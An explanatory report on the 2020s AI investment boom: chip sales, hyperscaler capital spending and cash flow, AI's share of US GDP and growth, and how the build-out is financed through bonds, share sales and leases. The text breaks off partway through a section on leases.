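# The AI Boom of the 2020s: Investment, Scaling and How Long It Can Last

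## What is the AI boom, and what would it mean for it to end?

The AI boom is the rapid growth of artificial intelligence, and of spending on it, that began in the early 2020s. Its main products are large language models, programs that learn to predict text by training on enormous amounts of it and can then answer questions, write software and do office work. Training and running them takes millions of specialised chips, housed in data centres, the largest of which use as much power as a city. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, puts spending on these chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year.

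People who ask when the boom will end may be asking when share prices or spending will fall, when computing power will stop growing, or when the models will stop improving. These can happen at different times, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating evidence about one as evidence about the others.

### How the boom began

The technical groundwork took about a decade. Deep learning trains a network of many layers by adjusting its millions or billions of internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples. It came to dominate AI research from 2012, after two long slumps in funding known as "AI winters". In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network design that processes all the words of a passage in parallel and therefore suits chips built to do many calculations at once. Larger transformers trained on more text made fewer errors, and the improvement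 was regular enough for researchers to fit formulas to it, called scaling laws. By 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 could write fluent prose, though few people outside the field had tried it.

That changed in November 2022, when OpenAI put a chatbot called ChatGPT on the web. An estimated 100 million people visited it in January 2023.

Spending on AI chips rose within months. Nvidia, an American company previously known for video-game graphics chips, designed the processors on which most large models ran. In August 2023 Nvidia (2023) reported quarterly data-centre revenue of $10.3 billion, up 171% from a year earlier. Two quarters later, Nvidia (2024) reported $18.4 billion, up 409% from a year earlier. Language models did not account for all of this revenue. Nvidia's *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary* also lists recommendation engines, which choose what people see in their feeds and online shops, among the uses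 of the chips. Growth then settled at around 70% a year, by Epoch AI's estimate, before picking up again. Nvidia (2025) reported data-centre revenue of $51.2 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2025. Revenue for the same quarter of 2026 was $107.6 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), which is roughly thirty times the level at the start of 2023.

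Coding agents are part of the reason for the second acceleration. A coding agent is a language model connected to a programmer's tools, so that it can read files, write code, run it and try again when a test fails. One task may run the model hundreds of times, which uses far more computing power than a chat. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, places the turning point in November 2025. *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (Willison, 2026) recalls that the title of best model changed hands five times that month between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, on a ranking that Willison admits rested mostly on "vibes". Revenue figures are firmer evidence. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had annualised revenue of about $9 billion at the end of 2025, over $30 billion in early April 2026 and over $47 billion in May, according to company announcements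 that Willison (2026) collected. *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times, 2026) attributes much of that growth to businesses using Claude to write software and handle office work.

### Who pays whom

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, likes to describe the industry as a "five-layer cake", as he did at the World Economic Forum in Davos, according to Nvidia's *'Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History'*. The bottom layer is energy, for which companies such as GE Vernova supply generating equipment. The second is chips. Nvidia designs about 80% of them and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, according to The Week's *The AI bubble*; Broadcom, AMD and Google design most of the others. The third layer is data centres. Their largest owners are the hyperscalers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. Neoclouds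 such as CoreWeave are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The fourth layer is the frontier labs, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable models. The top layer is applications. Some belong to the labs, as ChatGPT does, and others to software companies that pay for a lab's model, as Microsoft does when its Copilot assistant runs on Claude.

Goods and services move up through these layers and money moves down. For example, a business might buy access to Claude through Amazon's cloud. Anthropic sold 47% of its output through Amazon and Google in 2025. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) calculates that the two kept about 16 cents of each dollar as a fee. Anthropic then pays for the chips that Claude runs on. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure against revenue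 of $16.3 billion, or about 55 cents per dollar earned, and much of that went back to the same cloud companies. They in turn buy chips and electricity. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making its products, was 74.8% in its latest quarter, so about a quarter of what customers pay covers that direct cost.

The layers overlap. Google designs chips, owns data centres, develops models and sells applications. Amazon and Google are large investors in Anthropic, and they also supply it, resell its models and compete with it. Some of the money that AI developers pay their suppliers therefore began as investment from suppliers, an arrangement that critics call circular financing.

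### Terms for money and computing

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as chips, servers, buildings and power equipment. Accountants spread the cost over the years in which the company expects to use the asset, so profits can look healthy for some time while cash runs down. Free cash flow, which is the cash that operations generate minus capex, falls as soon as the money is spent. If a company's operations bring in $100 billion and it spends $90 billion on data centres, its free cash flow is $10 billion, whatever profit it reports. To spend $120 billion, it must draw down savings, borrow or sell shares.

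Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a year. Anthropic reportedly takes the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by use, multiplies them by 13, and adds twelve times its monthly subscription income (Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, quoted in Willison 2026). Anthropic ended 2025 with a run-rate of about $9 billion, but its revenue for the year was just under $4.6 billion. When sales are rising fast, a run-rate is a better guide to the coming year than last year's accounts. It doesn't guarantee that revenue, however, because customers who pay by use can stop at any time.

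Compute means the computing power used to train or run AI models. Analysts measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP), data centres' electrical capacity, or chips. Because chips differ, they often use peak speed to convert them into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from early in the boom. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Perhaps 16 million of them were running by then, assuming installation takes three months.

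Labs use compute for training and inference. To train a model, a lab runs data through a network until the network's internal numbers settle, and it pays for this before the model has earned anything. Inference is running the finished model for users, and its cost rises with every question they ask. The same chips can generally do both, so a lab short of money could cut back on training and keep serving its customers. Its revenue would hold up for a while, but its progress would slow.

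### Three endings and how to recognise them

Investment is the easiest of the three to measure. The investment boom has ended when the combined capex of the hyperscalers (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) over a year falls below the previous year's. Epoch AI puts recent growth at about 70% a year, so growth could slow a great deal without meeting this test. The measure includes some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and leaves out the neoclouds, which matter more each year. In Nvidia's quarter to October 2026, sales to hyperscale customers rose 71% from a year earlier to $60.1 billion, while sales to smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises rose 195% to $47.5 billion. If neoclouds made up for a dip in hyperscaler capex, the test would be met even though the boom had not ended.

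This report measures the compute boom by the computing power available to the frontier labs. OpenAI is the best-documented case, because it has published the electrical capacity of the data centres it rents. From those figures, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, growing about fourfold a year. The compute boom will have ended when growth at the leading labs drops well below that rate and stays there. Epoch AI acknowledges that two annual increases at one company are limited evidence of a trend, though its analyst expected roughly another fourfold increase in 2026.

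The world's total stock of AI compute grew more slowly, about threefold in 2025. Labs can grow their compute faster than the total only by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15% to 20% at the end of 2025, and if they quadrupled their compute each year while the world tripled its own, their share would double in two and a half years. Eventually they would have no more chips to rent from others, and their growth would slow to the world's pace even if capex were still rising.

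Capability is the hardest to pin down. Once models answer nearly everything on a single test correctly, its scores can't show further progress. It is more sensible to use a broad measure, such as an index that combines many tests, or the time horizon, which is the length of task (in hours of a skilled person's work) that a model can complete at a set success rate. The capability boom has ended when progress on several such measures slows clearly. How much slowing counts as clear is a matter of judgement, unlike whether capex has fallen.

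A fall in share prices, which is what newspapers usually report, is different from all three endings. A bubble is a period in which asset prices exceed what future earnings will justify, and it can burst before spending changes. In the autumn of 2026, for example, the Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy with technology shares, reached a record on October 6 and had lost all its gains for the year by late November, according to UA.News' *US Nasdaq loses yearly gains amid AI stock sell-off* (2026). International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens* reports that Nvidia's shares fell to $124.50 on November 20, about half their high of $243.37. Huang's temporary departure that month deepened the fall, but investors had also begun to doubt whether spending on data centres, much of it with borrowed money, would pay off, as Head Topics' *AI Stocks Slide as Nvidia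 Rally Fades, Investors Await Fed Inflation Data* describes. Meanwhile, Google released three Gemini 4 models within a month, and Nvidia announced the record quarter described above. A fall in a chipmaker's share price does not slow training on chips already installed. The record quarter is weaker evidence of continued spending than it seems, because it closed on October 25 and customers had placed their orders well before the worst of the selling.

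Compute would keep growing even if spending stopped growing. Suppose the stock of chips has just tripled from one unit to three, with two units bought that year. Spending then stays flat, but each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year, which is the historical rate Epoch AI gives. The next year's purchases add 2.6 units and bring the stock to 5.6, and the year after that it reaches almost 9. Annual growth drops from threefold to 1.9-fold and then to 1.6-fold (ignoring chips that wear out). By the measure above, the compute boom would be over within a year of spending levelling off, yet after two years labs would have almost three times the computing power they had when it levelled off. Epoch AI expects no sudden "wall" in AI progress if spending stalls, because compute growth would slow long before it stopped, and researchers could keep improving methods with the machines they have.

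### How the three depend on each other

Over a longer period the endings are connected, because each part of the boom depends on another. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), argues that more compute allows better research and more capable models, which attract users and bring in revenue to buy more compute. As evidence, Friar reports that OpenAI's data-centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Over the same years, its annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion.

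The match is striking, but it doesn't show that more compute caused the higher revenue. A lab with more revenue can rent more chips, so the two would rise together even if extra compute did little for sales. Friar also claims that OpenAI would have grown even faster with more compute. That is plausible, since the company was turning down demand for lack of chips, but Friar also has an incentive to say it because she has to persuade investors to pay for more chips.

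Labs order most of their compute based on revenue they hope to have, because, as Friar notes, they must commit to capacity years in advance. By early 2026 Anthropic's long-term commitments exceeded $417 billion, according to Reuters, about ninety times its 2025 revenue. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) points out that the company's annual revenue has to reach the hundreds of billions to meet such bills. Anthropic's revenue in the first three quarters of 2026 was $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion. The last increase, 45% in three months, would be exceptional at almost any other company, but it was much smaller than the one before, and a plan of this kind depends on the growth rate as much as on the level of revenue.

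Disappointment can spread through the same loop. On December 4, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was almost 20% below its internal target. That afternoon Nvidia's shares were down 8.4%, Oracle's 9.6% and CoreWeave's nearly 13%, according to the German market report *Nvidia Aktie stürzt über 8 Prozent ab* (2026). Oracle is building data centres for OpenAI under a contract worth about $300 billion. The revenue news explains only part of the drop, because poor employment figures and fresh political trouble for Huang came out the same day. Lower share prices make it harder to raise money for future chip orders, though they don't cancel existing ones. Companies that depend on outside capital feel this soonest. The listed neoclouds have borrowed $100 billion, nine times their annual revenue, by The Week's count. Alphabet could keep building for much longer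 because it has a profitable advertising business.

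## How much is being spent, and how large is that for an economy?

According to Vanguard, an American asset manager, the hyperscalers' combined capex rose from $97 billion in 2020 to $131 billion in 2021 and $159 billion in 2022. It slipped to $154 billion in 2023, then climbed to $241 billion in 2024, $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure includes an estimate for the final months of the year. Vanguard does not name the companies it counts, but the 2026 total is consistent with the combined spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. *The macro implications of the AI investment boom* (Slok, van Steenis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first four plan to spend $720-740 billion between them and that analysts expect about $56 billion from Oracle.

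Capex grew 73% in 2025 and 87% in 2026, so spending is still accelerating. Annual totals can mislead, though. Capex fell in 2023 because the companies cut spending on things other than AI, even as Nvidia's data-centre sales rose sharply. By the test given earlier, that fall would count as the end of an investment boom.

S&P Global (2026) calculates that these five companies made 13% of the capex of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, in 2020 and 30% in 2025. Analysts expect 52% by 2028. Some of the recent increase in spending is due to inflation. Computer prices fell for decades, but The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* reports that they rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026. The number of machines bought has therefore grown less than the amount spent on them.

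### The third quarter of 2026 and the plans for 2027

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent just over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Amazon's capex rose 118%, Alphabet's 114% and Meta's 80%. Amazon spent $51.1 billion of its total on its cloud business. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) reports that Microsoft spent about $5 billion less than it had planned.

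| Company | Capex, Q3 2026 | 2026 guidance in January | In July | In October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7bn | $200bn | $220bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $51.4bn | $175-185bn | $195-205bn | $195-205bn |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | over $140bn (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $175bn | $170bn |
| Meta | $34.9bn | $115-135bn | $130-145bn | $135-145bn |
| Total | $210.2bn | over $640bn | $720-745bn | $720-740bn |

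The total fell slightly between July and October because Microsoft cut its guidance (what a company tells investors to expect) after outside suppliers were late in delivering computing capacity. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) records that Alphabet had raised its guidance in July because capacity was arriving faster than expected. Both changes suggest that the pace of spending depended more on the supply of computing capacity than on any wish to economise.

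For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Microsoft said in July that it expected growth in its financial year to June 2027, according to *Over $700 Billion for 2026*, an industry site's survey of the companies' guidance. None of these statements includes a figure, but Fitzgerald thinks the four companies are likely to spend $1 trillion. The analysts whose forecasts Vanguard collects expect its wider group to spend about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then $1.1 to $1.2 trillion a year to 2030. If they are right, spending will stop growing rapidly in about a year but remain at a record level.

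### Why the totals differ

Other counts put the third quarter at $207 billion rather than $210 billion, probably because companies define capex differently, especially when they use finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat as purchases. Suppose a company takes a $10 billion data centre on a ten-year finance lease. Under the definitions Epoch AI sets out, Microsoft would report the full $10 billion when the lease began. Meta would report only the principal it repaid, perhaps $250 million a quarter, and Alphabet would report nothing, because its figure covers only cash paid for property and equipment. An analyst who adds up the companies' headline figures therefore combines different measures, and one who corrects for this gets a different total.

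Such differences may also partly explain a much larger gap. Slok and colleagues report that analysts expect the five companies to spend $892 billion in 2026, over $100 billion more than the guidance and Vanguard's total imply.

Mixed definitions can create a false slowdown. Amazon's guidance covers only cash spending, while Fitzgerald's count of spending includes Amazon's finance leases. By that count, the four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September. Subtracting this from their guidance understates fourth-quarter spending, leaving $205-225 billion, hardly more than in the third quarter. Alphabet's guidance, which doesn't have this problem, implies a jump from $51 billion in the third quarter to $63-73 billion in the fourth.

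All these totals exclude some of the construction that the hyperscalers have initiated. Meta, for example, owns only 20% of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will rent the buildings when they are ready.

### AI investment as a share of GDP

US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year, is about $31 trillion. Published estimates of AI investment range from under 1% to over 6% of GDP, mainly because they count different things.

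*The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026), an Epoch AI analysis, gives the narrowest estimate. It covers US spending on computers, networking equipment and data-centre buildings. To separate AI from ordinary office computing, it extends the 2015-2022 trend in computer purchases to the present and attributes everything above the trend to AI. This puts AI spending at about 0.8% of GDP in early 2026. The estimate is too low if companies have cut their other computer purchases in favour of AI.

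A simpler method divides the hyperscalers' capex by US GDP. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) puts the result at 1.4% for 2025 and, on analysts' forecasts, roughly 3% a year from 2027 to 2029. Slok is chief economist at the investment firm Apollo. This method compares worldwide spending with one country's output. Epoch AI assumes that about 70% of hyperscaler spending is in the United States, which would lower the 3% to about 2%.

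In *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia University, estimates spending from construction plans instead of budgets. He puts the cost of a 200-megawatt AI data centre at $8.2 billion: $2.2 billion for the facility, $0.4 billion for power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. Developers have announced or planned up to 200 gigawatts of new US capacity for 2026 to 2032, equivalent to a thousand such sites, which would cost $8.2 trillion. Spread over eight years, that is 2.8% of GDP, assuming GDP grows 5% a year.

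Van Nieuwerburgh's more recent figure is 3.63%, according to the economics blog Noahpinion. Banks and ratings agencies get lower numbers because they add up the dollars companies have announced, while Van Nieuwerburgh assumes the same buildings will cost more than the companies expect. The estimate also depends on developers finishing what they announce. US data centres have a capacity of about 50 gigawatts today, and the plans would multiply that by five. If developers completed only half of the planned capacity, the share would halve.

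The investment bank Jefferies counts all business investment in software and information-processing equipment, which came to 5.35% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, according to NDTV Profit. This measure is useful for comparing two technology booms, but it is a poor measure of AI alone because much of the spending has little to do with AI. Knightley points out in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* that the category includes photocopiers and medical instruments. It stood at 4.46% of GDP in December 2000, before large language models existed.

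The highest figure, over 6%, comes from Dylan Patel, a semiconductor analyst whom Noahpinion cites. Patel adds chips, energy and the equipment in chip factories. Many of those factories are in Taiwan and South Korea, so his figure too compares worldwide spending with US output.

| What the estimate counts | AI boom | Dotcom boom | Railways |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computers, networks and buildings in the US (Juniewicz) | 0.8% in early 2026 | no matching figure | no matching figure |
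| Hyperscaler capex, single years (Slok) | 1.4% in 2025, about 3% forecast for 2027-29 | 1.2% at the telecom peak in 2000 | no matching figure |
| Hyperscaler capex, average (Slok and colleagues) | 1.9%, 2022-29 | 1.1%, telecom, 1996-2003 | 2.3%, 1865-90 |
| Announced US construction, average (Van Nieuwerburgh, March draft) | 2.8%, 2025-32 | 0.8%, telecom, 1996-2003 | 2.4%, 1865-90 |
| All software and information processing (Jefferies, in NDTV Profit) | 5.35% in Q3 2026 | 4.46% in December 2000 | not applicable |
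| Chips, chip-factory equipment and energy as well (Patel, in Noahpinion) | over 6% | no matching figure | about 5.4% at the peak, railways only |

The AI boom is larger than the dotcom boom on every measure that covers both, from a fifth larger on Jefferies' measure to more than three times as large on Van Nieuwerburgh's. AI and the railways are closer in size, and which is larger can depend on the years compared. Railway spending peaked at about 5.4%, well above its 25-year average and higher than any estimate for AI except Patel's. To be comparable with Patel's estimate, the railway figure would have to include the ironworks and coal mines that supplied the lines.

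Americans invested 2.3% of GDP a year in railways for 25 years, which adds up to more than half of one year's output. Eight years of AI spending at 1.9% of GDP would add up to 15% of a year's output, or 22% at Van Nieuwerburgh's 2.8%. AI companies may be spending as large a share of GDP as the railway builders did, but they would have to continue for much longer than eight years to match the railways' total relative to the economy.

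The housing boom of the 2000s was larger than either in a single year, at 6.6% of GDP in 2005. In its fastest years, housing investment rose by 0.5 percentage points of GDP a year, while telecom investment in the 1990s rose by about 0.15. Slok calculates that data-centre investment will rise faster than both, by 0.85 points a year between 2025 and 2027, if forecasts are right. Economic growth depends more on this rate of change than on the level of spending.

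### How a data centre enters GDP

Statisticians calculate GDP by adding consumption, investment, government spending and exports, then subtracting imports. They subtract imports because the other items include them, and GDP is meant to cover only domestic production.

If a data centre costs $100 and $60 of that pays for imported chips, investment rises by $100 and imports rise by $60. GDP includes investment but subtracts imports, so it rises by $40, which is the value of the work done in the United States, such as construction and engineering. The $60 is subtracted because the chips were made abroad, and importing them doesn't reduce American production.

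Growth depends on how spending changes from one year to the next. If the company builds an identical data centre the following year, it adds $40 to GDP again but nothing to growth. If it instead spends $150, with $90 on imported chips, it adds $60 to GDP, $20 more than the year before, and that $20 counts as growth. If capex levelled off at $777 billion, it would stop contributing to growth, and a decline would subtract from it.

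Timing complicates the quarterly figures. Suppose the chips arrive in September and the company installs them in October. In the third quarter, imports and inventories (the goods companies hold in stock) both rise by $60, so the net effect on GDP is zero. In the fourth quarter, investment rises by $100 and inventories fall by $60, which leaves the correct $40. An economist who counts investment and imports but ignores inventories will wrongly conclude that AI spending subtracted $60 from GDP in one quarter and added $100 in the next.

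Once a data centre is running, its services can also add to GDP. A consumer's ChatGPT subscription counts as consumption, and a foreign company's use of an American data centre counts as an export. But when an American carmaker pays for AI, the payment is a cost of making cars and is not counted separately. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) suggests that these sales could soon contribute about as much to GDP as the investment does. The estimates below cover only investment.

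### How much US growth comes from AI?

Estimates of how much AI investment contributed to US economic growth in 2025 range from nearly all of it to almost none. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of the year. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* reports that Goldman Sachs economists later concluded that AI investment made "basically zero" difference over the whole year. Furman did not subtract imports, but Carpinelli and colleagues, economists at the Bank of Italy, did so for the first nine months and found that technology investment supplied about 20% of growth.

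Hardware imports then surged in the year's last quarter. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), puts AI's contribution to growth in that quarter at 0.75 percentage points before subtracting imports and 0.14 after, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). TD Securities, a Canadian investment bank, estimates that AI lowered growth by almost 0.6 points in the same quarter, according to FXStreet's *US GDP*. The bank starts from nearly the same investment figure but subtracts 1.3 points for imports, about twice as much as the Fed economists, partly because it includes semiconductors as well as computers. A negative contribution is hard to take literally, since building data centres doesn't destroy American output, but chips waiting in warehouses would produce one, as in the example above.

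Carpinelli and colleagues warn that official statistics may also understate AI's contribution by recording some AI servers as supplies that a company uses up, rather than as investment. Those servers would then count as imports but not as investment.

The claims for 2026 differ for the same reasons. Apollo's *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth* attributes 1.3 percentage points of roughly 2% growth over three quarters to AI, and Jefferies estimates a similar share over four quarters. Apollo's figure ignores imports, as Freedom Bunker's *Q3 GDP Revised Sharply Higher To 4.3%* (2026) notes. Knightley, an economist at the Dutch bank ING, shows how much the method alone can change the result. Over the year to the second quarter of 2026, all information-processing equipment, software and data-centre construction accounted for 50% of growth. Leaving out equipment such as photocopiers lowers the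 figure to 44%, and subtracting net imports of computers and chips lowers it to 36%. Because some of the remaining investment is ordinary IT, Knightley puts AI's share at about a third.

That is the most convincing of these estimates, because it subtracts imports and avoids most of the timing problem by comparing whole years. Single quarters can be misleading, as the third quarter shows. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3%, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), and business investment was exceptionally strong. Yet AI investment added almost exactly as much to growth as AI imports subtracted, according to Investimenti Magazine's *AI, investimenti e importazioni*. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* considers only the imported equipment, which took about 1.5 points off growth, and so presents AI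 as a drag on the economy. Inventories added another 1.64 points that quarter, and some of that may well have been AI hardware waiting to be installed.

Even a correct figure doesn't measure how much slower the economy would have grown without AI, because some of the builders and money would have gone to other projects. Business investment outside technology fell year over year for six straight quarters up to early 2026, and Knightley suspects that AI displaced some of it. The boom has also raised share prices, and richer shareholders spend more. Knightley estimates this extra spending at about $144 billion a year, or 0.44% of GDP. The estimate is generous because it credits AI with the entire $33 trillion rise in household financial wealth since ChatGPT appeared.

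The direct effect of a downturn in AI investment would be modest at first. CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* cites an estimate by Capital Economics, a consultancy, that a 10% fall would take about 0.1% off GDP growth. The worked example gives the same result. The $777 billion is 2.5% of GDP, so a 10% fall would be 0.25% of GDP, and the 40% of that which is domestic production comes to 0.1%. A collapse would do more damage, particularly if share prices also fell and wealthy households cut their spending.

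### Spending outside the United States

The $60 of imported chips in the example adds to other countries' GDP. Taiwan makes most of the advanced processors and South Korea much of the memory, while Mexico and Vietnam have become large exporters of servers. In the first half of 2025, AI-related goods were about 15% of world merchandise trade but accounted for nearly half of its growth, according to World Trade Organization figures that the Federal Reserve (2026) cites. A fall in American capex would therefore hurt these countries early, by reducing their exports.

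The available figures for comparing China with other economies cover data-centre capacity rather than capex. Slok and colleagues give 52 gigawatts for the United States at the end of 2025, 28 for China and 17 for Europe. Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and Baidu are the main Chinese operators. China's share of global AI compute could be quite different from its share of capacity, because the figures include data centres that do no AI work and a gigawatt of older chips provides much less compute than a gigawatt of new ones. American prices can't be used to convert these capacities into spending, since construction and equipment costs differ between countries.

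Europe has attracted much less of the investment. *AI and Financial Stability* (Slok, 2026) treats this as a main reason the American economy has outgrown others. Companies plan large expansions in Asia and the Middle East. Some of this spending will appear in the American totals, because the hyperscalers do perhaps 30% of their building abroad.

Buying AI hardware adds little to growth in a country that imports most of it. Canadian purchases of computer equipment rose 28% in the first half of 2026, but 75% of the equipment came from abroad. Global News' *AI is not adding to Canada's GDP* reports that economists at the Royal Bank of Canada therefore see almost no effect on GDP so far.

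## Where does the money come from?

Until recently the hyperscalers paid for their data centres mainly with cash from advertising, software, online shopping and cloud services. *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle generated $542.9 billion from their operations between January and September 2026 but spent $556.9 billion on capex. The $14 billion shortfall was the first in figures that go back to 2011. In the same months of 2025 the five had a surplus of $143.5 billion. Their operating cash flow then rose 29% to a record, but their capex doubled.

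### When capex overtook cash flow

In June 2026, Epoch AI extended past trends to estimate when the five companies' capex would exceed their operating cash flow. Between the spring of 2023 and early 2026, capex had grown about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. If both trends continued, capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. *The Crossover* (scenarica, 2026) lists Epoch AI's estimates for each company. The table compares them with the free cash flow the companies later reported. Most of the reported figures come from Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, which summarizes Financial Times reporting.

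| Company | Crossover expected in June | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | already past | about -$6bn |
| Amazon | mid-2026 | -$33.5bn |
| Alphabet | Q1 2027 | -$9.1bn |
| Meta | Q3 2027 | -$2.1bn |
| Microsoft | Q3 2028 | +$18.6bn |

Oracle's figure is an estimate. CryptoPotato's *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI* (2026) cites a total of minus $32 billion for the five companies from Binance Research, which is part of a cryptocurrency exchange. The other four companies account for about minus $26 billion of that, which leaves about minus $6 billion for Oracle.

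Epoch AI correctly predicted the quarter when the combined figure would turn negative, but Alphabet's turned negative two quarters earlier than it predicted and Meta's a year earlier. The combined shortfall was also larger than analysts expected. Jefferies had forecast a $12 billion shortfall for the quarter, according to Business Today's *AI boom's hidden bill* (2026), less than half the actual amount.

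In the third quarter, Amazon's operations generated $42.4 billion and it spent $75.9 billion on capex, which left free cash flow of minus $33.5 billion. Amazon (2026) reports free cash flow for the previous twelve months instead, which by coincidence was minus $42.4 billion. A quarter earlier, the twelve-month figure was minus $7.6 billion, according to advertising.gr's *Amazon* (2026). It fell by $34.8 billion because the latest quarter replaced one with a small surplus. Amazon still made a net profit of $20.7 billion in the quarter, because little of that capex counts as a cost yet.

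Meta's free cash flow turned negative in the third quarter of 2026. It fell from $12.39 billion in the first quarter to $784 million in the second and minus $2.12 billion in the third (Meta, 2026). After only one negative quarter, it could easily recover, especially as Meta expects at least $8 billion more revenue in the fourth.

However, analysts expect the gap to widen for the group as a whole. In July they predicted that the five companies' annual capex would rise by $534 billion between 2025 and 2027, but their operating cash flow by only about $340 billion (Khaleej Times, *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure*, 2026). *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports a forecast that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft will spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses generate. The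 $1.8 trillion may be too low, since Fitzgerald expects the same four companies to spend $1 trillion in 2027 alone.

### Bonds and share sales

The companies first cut buybacks, which are purchases of their own shares that return cash to shareholders. The five spent $13.6 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2026, down 83% from a year earlier, while their dividends rose slightly to $37 billion. Free cash flow doesn't include either payment, so the five had to find about $65 billion from savings, borrowing or share sales to cover both the $14 billion shortfall and the payments to shareholders. Further cuts to buybacks can't save much, because Microsoft is almost the only one still buying back shares.

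Most of the companies have large savings, though The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* names Oracle as the exception. Meta, for example, held $82 billion in cash and securities at the end of September. The companies with savings have still chosen to raise money early. Amazon took on $48.1 billion of long-term debt in the third quarter, and Alphabet raised $29 billion from debt and about $12.4 billion from shares, by Murugaboopathy's count. The total is twice the two companies' combined shortfall for the quarter, though some of it may replace older debt.

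Much of this borrowing is through corporate bonds, which are loans that a company divides into small pieces and sells to investors. The company pays the interest from its total earnings, so if a customer of Amazon's data centres stopped paying, Amazon's shareholders would bear the loss, and its bondholders would lose money only if Amazon itself could not pay its debts.

AI-related bond sales in US dollars reached about $419 billion by mid-October, around 90% more than in all of 2025, according to CryptoPotato. In 2025 the investment bank Morgan Stanley expected corporate debt to supply only about $200 billion for data centres over four years, according to an estimate that Van Nieuwerburgh cites. The two figures may not cover the same bonds, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

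Selling new shares raises money that the company never has to repay. Buyers share in any losses, and existing shareholders end up with a smaller part of the company. In January 2026, three economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, doubted that share sales would play much of a role, because they can be slow and expensive (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, *Financing the AI boom*, 2026). Five months later, Alphabet sold $84.75 billion of shares, one of the largest offerings in corporate history, alongside a $10 billion investment by Berkshire Hathaway, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026).

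In the autumn Meta announced a plan to raise up to $97.5 billion. Globes' *הנתון שמסביר מה מבהיל כל כך את וול סטריט* (2026) breaks this down into $25 billion of ordinary shares, $12.5 billion of preferred shares that pay 6.5% a year and can convert into ordinary ones, and up to $60 billion of non-voting shares to be sold later. Selling non-voting shares lets Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, raise money without weakening his control.

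### Leases and special purpose vehicles

A company can also rent a data centre from a developer, which borrows money to build it and repays the lenders from the rent. If the tenant stops paying, the developer loses its income, and the lenders lose money unless a new tenant pays enough to cover the debt. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, the credit-rating agency Moody's finds that hyperscalers have promised about $970 billion in future rent, of which $660 billion does not yet appear on their balance sheets.

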